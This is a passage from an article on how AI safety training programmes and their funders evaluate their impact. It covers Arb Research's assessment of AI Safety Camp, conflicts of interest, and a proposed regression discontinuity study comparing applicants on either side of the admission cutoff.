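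These replies don't address whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. 80,000 Hours has come closest, noting that in 15 of its headhunting cases the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. The question matters more as programmes grow, because if junior jobs are scarce, a programme with a high placement rate may mostly be changing who gets them. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025.

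Funders also have some evidence of their own. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff, argues that the team's surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk point to large and predictable effects from past programmes. Surveying people across the field is a useful check because it doesn't depend on which alumni answer a programme's email. But it leaves out everyone who took a course and didn't go on to work in the field, and it still relies on people's guesses about what they would have done without the programme.

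### ML4Good and shared credit

More than one programme can count the same career as a success. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of over 600 profiles from nine fellowships, found that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. The overlap probably starts before the fellowships. ML4Good (2026), which runs eight-day bootcamps, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course, and lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone. If someone did all three and then got a job, each programme could count them as a success, and a funder who added up the totals would count one new researcher three times.

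ML4Good chose bootcamps partly because of cost. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked there, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and that the bootcamp had produced the most full-time commitments to AI safety for the money. A bootcamp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, roughly three times what BlueDot spent per student in 2022. To match BlueDot's £7,520 per redirected person, each bootcamp would need to redirect three or four of its 20 participants.

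ML4Good was not among the 17 audited programmes, but the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to estimate outcomes for people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. Staff chose the outcome measures after the bootcamps but before surveying alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort.

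## Evaluation by outsiders

Of the 17 audited programmes, only AI Safety Camp has paid outsiders to assess it and published the full result. The camp, which began in 2018, puts people who want to try AI safety research into small teams that work on a project for a few weeks or months. Its organisers hired Arb Research, a consultancy, which published its assessment in 2024.

### What Arb found

Arb used two kinds of evidence. First, it looked up the publications of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and were long enough ago for participants to have published since. Excluding camp projects and any follow-up work, 21 of them had published on AI after the camp but not before. Arb then removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career after the camp.

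Arb also surveyed alumni and got 24 replies. Four people said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. To allow for bias in who replied, Arb also calculated a very cautious conversion rate of 1.6% (four people out of 249), which assumes the camp had no effect on anyone who didn't reply.

Arb's lead investigator settled on a rate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. At best, then, $60,000 produces ten new researchers at $6,000 each, and at worst $300,000 produces five at $60,000 each. The same sum with Arb's other rates gives a much wider range:

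| Share of participants who became researchers because of the camp | Cost per researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost per researcher at $300,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20.8% (21 of 101) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 7.9% (8 of 101) | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% (4 of 249) | $37,400 | $186,800 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one. This pairing would make sense if extra money raised the conversion rate, but Arb gave no evidence that it does.

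The 7.9% is probably the best of these rates, since 1.6% assumes that none of the more than 200 alumni who didn't respond benefited from the camp. But it is based on eight people, and allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Arb also had no comparison group. It acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight may not have needed the camp. One publication is also a lenient standard for calling someone a researcher, and Arb didn't try to judge the quality of their work.

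The investigator had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had really changed, but found several clear examples. This is mildly reassuring, because a sceptical evaluator is less likely to see successes that aren't there.

A bigger problem for donors was that the camp had changed. A reviewer for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for earlier camps, thought the project leaders had become markedly worse since 2021 and recommended against funding the camp. That judgement may have been wrong, but Arb's figures for older camps couldn't show whether it was.

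### How independent Arb was

An evaluation is independent if the programme doesn't control who does it, who pays for it, what data the evaluators see or whether they publish. Arb's assessment does badly on the first two, because the camp's organisers chose Arb and paid for the work. It does better on data, because Arb collected the publication records itself and an outsider could repeat the search. But Arb took its list of alumni's later jobs from the organisers' case for funding. Arb also invited two of the organisers to comment on a draft, which is a good way to catch errors but also gives a client the chance to argue for kinder wording.

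Arb's personal ties to the camp were even closer. Both of its directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community, which Arb disclosed at the top of the assessment. The assessment describes one of them as a typical example of a researcher the camp had produced. The organisers also list Arb's founding among the camp's successes, so Arb was assessing outcomes that included its own creation.

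Before Arb finished, the organisers put its preliminary figure of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher into an appeal for donations. The appeal did not include the $60,000 estimate or the 1.6%. One reader combined the figure with an alumnus's guess that the camp was 50 times cheaper than MATS, and asked whether MATS really cost $600,000 to $1.5 million per new researcher. The alumnus had almost certainly meant the cost per participant.

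A critic of the appeal objected that the assessment wasn't independent because the camp had commissioned it. The critic also thought Arb had measured the wrong thing, because the amount of good research matters more than the number of researchers if a few of them do most of the valuable work. The critic added that the camp had listed only two papers from 2022 or later.

Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, called the worry about independence valid, but said the organisers had asked Arb for neutral research and that one director had deliberately stood back and given the work to an investigator with no connection to the camp. He still advised readers to take the result "with a grain of salt" and look for weak premises. In response to the point about papers, another organiser said that most of the camp's value comes from the skills people gain, so their later research is a better measure.

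Ellen's reply is fair, and Arb did publish the figures least flattering to its client. The conflict of interest probably matters most in the step from 21 people to eight, which required judging whose change of career was plausible. A second evaluator with no ties to the camp could have repeated that step in a day or two.

### Whether commissioned studies look better

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compares evaluations that a teaching programme's developer carried out or paid for with evaluations by independent parties. It uses studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of research on teaching programmes. For the same programme, the developers' studies found effects 1.7 times as large on average, after adjusting for other differences between the studies.

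Wolf and colleagues found evidence against the innocent explanation that developers who commission studies have better programmes. They also found some evidence that developers are more likely to withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that funds a study expects a report whatever the result, while a developer can drop the study without reporting it. Developers may also write their own tests of success or leave out students who are unlikely to benefit, according to a summary in Kappan, an education magazine. Rebecca Wolf didn't think most of this was fraud. She told a reporter for The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research* that developers believe in their products and "want a study that puts the best face forward".

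By this standard, Arb's assessment counts as a developer's study, but dividing its results by 1.7 would be a mistake. The education studies mostly compared test scores between pupils who had a programme and pupils who didn't, and no AI safety programme has published a similar comparison. The bias probably runs in the same direction, because the motives are the same and AI safety programmes have at least as much freedom to choose what they measure and publish. It could even be larger, since deciding whether someone has changed career takes more judgement than marking a test.

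### Funders as evaluators

An alumnus who defended the camp agreed that an independently commissioned report would be better evidence, but asked who would have commissioned it. Funders are the obvious candidates. In reply to the 2026 audit of 17 programmes, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving had already investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but had never published the investigations. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.

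Kidd doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better. He argued that Coefficient Giving employs most of the leading grantmakers in AI safety, and that evaluators need to understand the research as well as the statistics. For example, people in the field still disagree about whether a standard method of training models on human feedback has made AI safer or more dangerous. An evaluator who counts only papers and jobs could give a harmful programme a high score. Even so, Kidd said he would welcome a "GiveWell for AI safety" and would fund one himself if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest.

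His critics replied that choosing grants and measuring effects are different jobs. GiveWell decides which health programmes to recommend, but relies on specialists' trials to find out whether a treatment works. They also pointed out that knowing a lot about AI safety doesn't make someone good at impact evaluation. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can check an unpublished investigation, learn from it or confirm what it covered. One critic suggested that the funder start by publishing its analyses of grants above $10 million.

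Kidd is right about the expertise needed to judge research, but finding out whether a fellow has a job in AI safety 18 months later requires much less expertise. Most programmes' outcome claims are about such jobs, so the critics have a stronger case here.

A funder's review is independent of the programme in some ways. The programme doesn't pay for it, choose who conducts it or control publication, and a funder that discovers a weak programme can spend the money elsewhere. But the funder has its own record to defend. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the Coefficient Giving team responsible for these grants gave away over $150 million in 2025, and MATS and BlueDot are among its biggest grantees. The post also describes two Coefficient Giving employees who credit workshops or fellowships with helping them enter the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's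 insularity* describes a small circle of funders and researchers who often work in the same buildings and know each other socially. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

The team has published part of one evaluation, a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, but has kept the written answers private. When asked to name the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%. Six people named MATS and five named the online course that became BlueDot's, though both were new during the years the survey mainly covered. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* warns that the team found some respondents through the programmes, and that people may have thought of its grantees because they knew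 who was asking.

Other organisations now cite this survey as evidence. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses it to argue that field-building works, but 80,000 Hours is one of the funder's grantees and came second in the survey, with 20%. The survey was the funder's evaluation of its own grants, and nobody independent has checked it.

Coefficient Giving does see a problem with how programmes measure results. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), written by a different team, covers a $13 million round of grants to 28 organisations, mostly outside AI safety. The team found that applicants tracked their outcomes in very different ways and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards. It had said almost the same thing in 2025, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, after a round for groups that promote effective giving. One of the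 2026 grants will help a fellowship for economists measure its long-term effect on careers and institutions, and AI safety programmes could ask for the same kind of grant.

### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked why donors had no public comparison of AI safety charities. People who replied said that any estimate of how much a charity reduces the risk of extinction would depend on made-up numbers. An Open Philanthropy employee who had once worked at GiveWell added that the field changes too fast for slow studies and has few mid-sized donors who would use the results. Another person blamed incentives, saying that large funders get their money whether or not they publish, and that in a small field it is uncomfortable to criticise people you know.

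A few people have made small attempts to address the lack of outside evaluation. *GiveWell for AI safety* reports about 20 hours of work on the idea, and *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of funding opportunities. Most of the objections to outside evaluation apply to estimates of extinction risk. An evaluator can find out whether a fellowship gets more people into AI safety jobs without taking a view on extinction or the moral value of future people.

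### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Laura Thomas-Walters, who carried out the audit, proposed following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, using a regression discontinuity design. This compares people just above an admission cutoff with people just below it. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Applicants with 71 are probably not much better than those with 69, but only the first group gets the fellowship. If 30% of applicants just below the cutoff later work in AI safety and 40% of those just above it do, the fellowship's effect on people near the cutoff is about 10 percentage points.

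The study would go as follows:

1. The programme and the evaluators define success before anyone looks at the results. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure.
2. They sort out consent. Applicants gave their details to get a place, so the programme must either ask them again or document a legitimate interest in using the data. The evaluators replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. Future application forms can include a box to tick.
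3. They preregister the study, which means posting the definitions and planned analysis publicly with a date.
4. The programme hands over the scores and admission decisions.
5. Researchers look up what each applicant did next, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally they don't know who got in.
6. They plot the outcomes against the scores, fit a line on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump between them.

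Without preregistration, a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if the results were good. Wolf and colleagues suspected this happened in education.

The method works best when scores are only a rough guide to ability, which seems to be the case. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later, the average rating barely changed but individual ratings moved a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest was first rated "below average". BlueDot's scores in 2024 were also poor at predicting who would do a good project.

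Many rejected applicants will apply elsewhere, though. If half of those just below the cutoff do a similar fellowship, the study partly measures the benefit of one fellowship over another, which would make training as a whole look less useful than it is.

### How many people it would take

Most programmes are too small to measure their effects alone. Even a simple comparison needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% success rate and a 30% one at the usual 5% significance level. With 60 in each group, it can reliably detect only a gap of about 24 percentage points or more, such as 54% against 30%, and would miss a true 10-point effect about four times in five. A regression discontinuity study needs even more people, because its estimate relies mainly on applicants near the cutoff.

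MATS now takes over 100 fellows at a time and would need at least four cohorts for a large enough sample, while LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 and would need about 25. Thomas-Walters therefore wanted programmes to pool their data, which would give an average effect across programmes but little information about any one of them. Readers may also take "no significant difference" in a small study to mean that a programme doesn't work.

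BlueDot is an exception because it could probably run a useful study by itself, provided it still turns away enough applicants to form a comparison group. Its staff believed that the 2022 course had redirected about 6% of the people it accepted. A simple comparison needs about 770 people in each group to detect a difference of that size, such as 26% versus 20%, and BlueDot says it trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone.

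### Objections from the programmes

Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that a bootcamp mainly exists for its best three participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th candidate, the last admitted, with the 16th wouldn't measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference near the cutoff. Neither side has data. But if a fellowship leads to even one organisation like Apollo Research that wouldn't otherwise exist, a study of borderline applicants will miss most of the fellowship's value. Such a study is more useful for deciding whether to fund ten more places than whether to fund the programme at all.

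Kidd objected mainly to a stronger design, suggested by a commenter, in which MATS would fill one round at random from among its best applicants. The admitted and rejected groups would then differ only by chance. Kidd replied that mentors choose the fellows, work unpaid and only want the best people. He also thought advanced AI might be only a few years away, so MATS shouldn't weaken a cohort and then wait 6 to 18 months for results.

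These are good reasons not to randomise a whole round, but they barely apply to the retrospective study, which changes nobody's admission. For older cohorts, the 18 months have already passed. Mentor choice does complicate the study, because if each mentor picks from interviews, there may be no single score that decides who gets in. MATS could then follow up the applicants whom mentors came closest to choosing, which would be weaker evidence but still better than asking alumni to guess.

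One compromise would be to use a lottery only for the last few places. Some commenters thought it unfair to reject a strong applicant by chance. Others said that the ranking near the cutoff is mostly noise, so a lottery that applicants know about in advance is no less fair. Programmes whose mentors don't choose the participants could try this fairly easily.

### Whether someone else would have got the job

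Evaluators have to ask employers whether they would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, because even a perfect study of applicants can't show this. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they fill a job, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Managers may flatter the person they have just hired, so it would help to check their answers against how long vacancies stay open and how often employers advertise them again.

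How much an extra person adds to the field probably depends on the type of job. A 2026 review of hiring in AI safety found a good supply of junior researchers but a shortage of experienced people to mentor them. Placement rates may therefore overstate how much an extra junior researcher adds, and a programme that trains research managers could do more good despite a lower placement rate.
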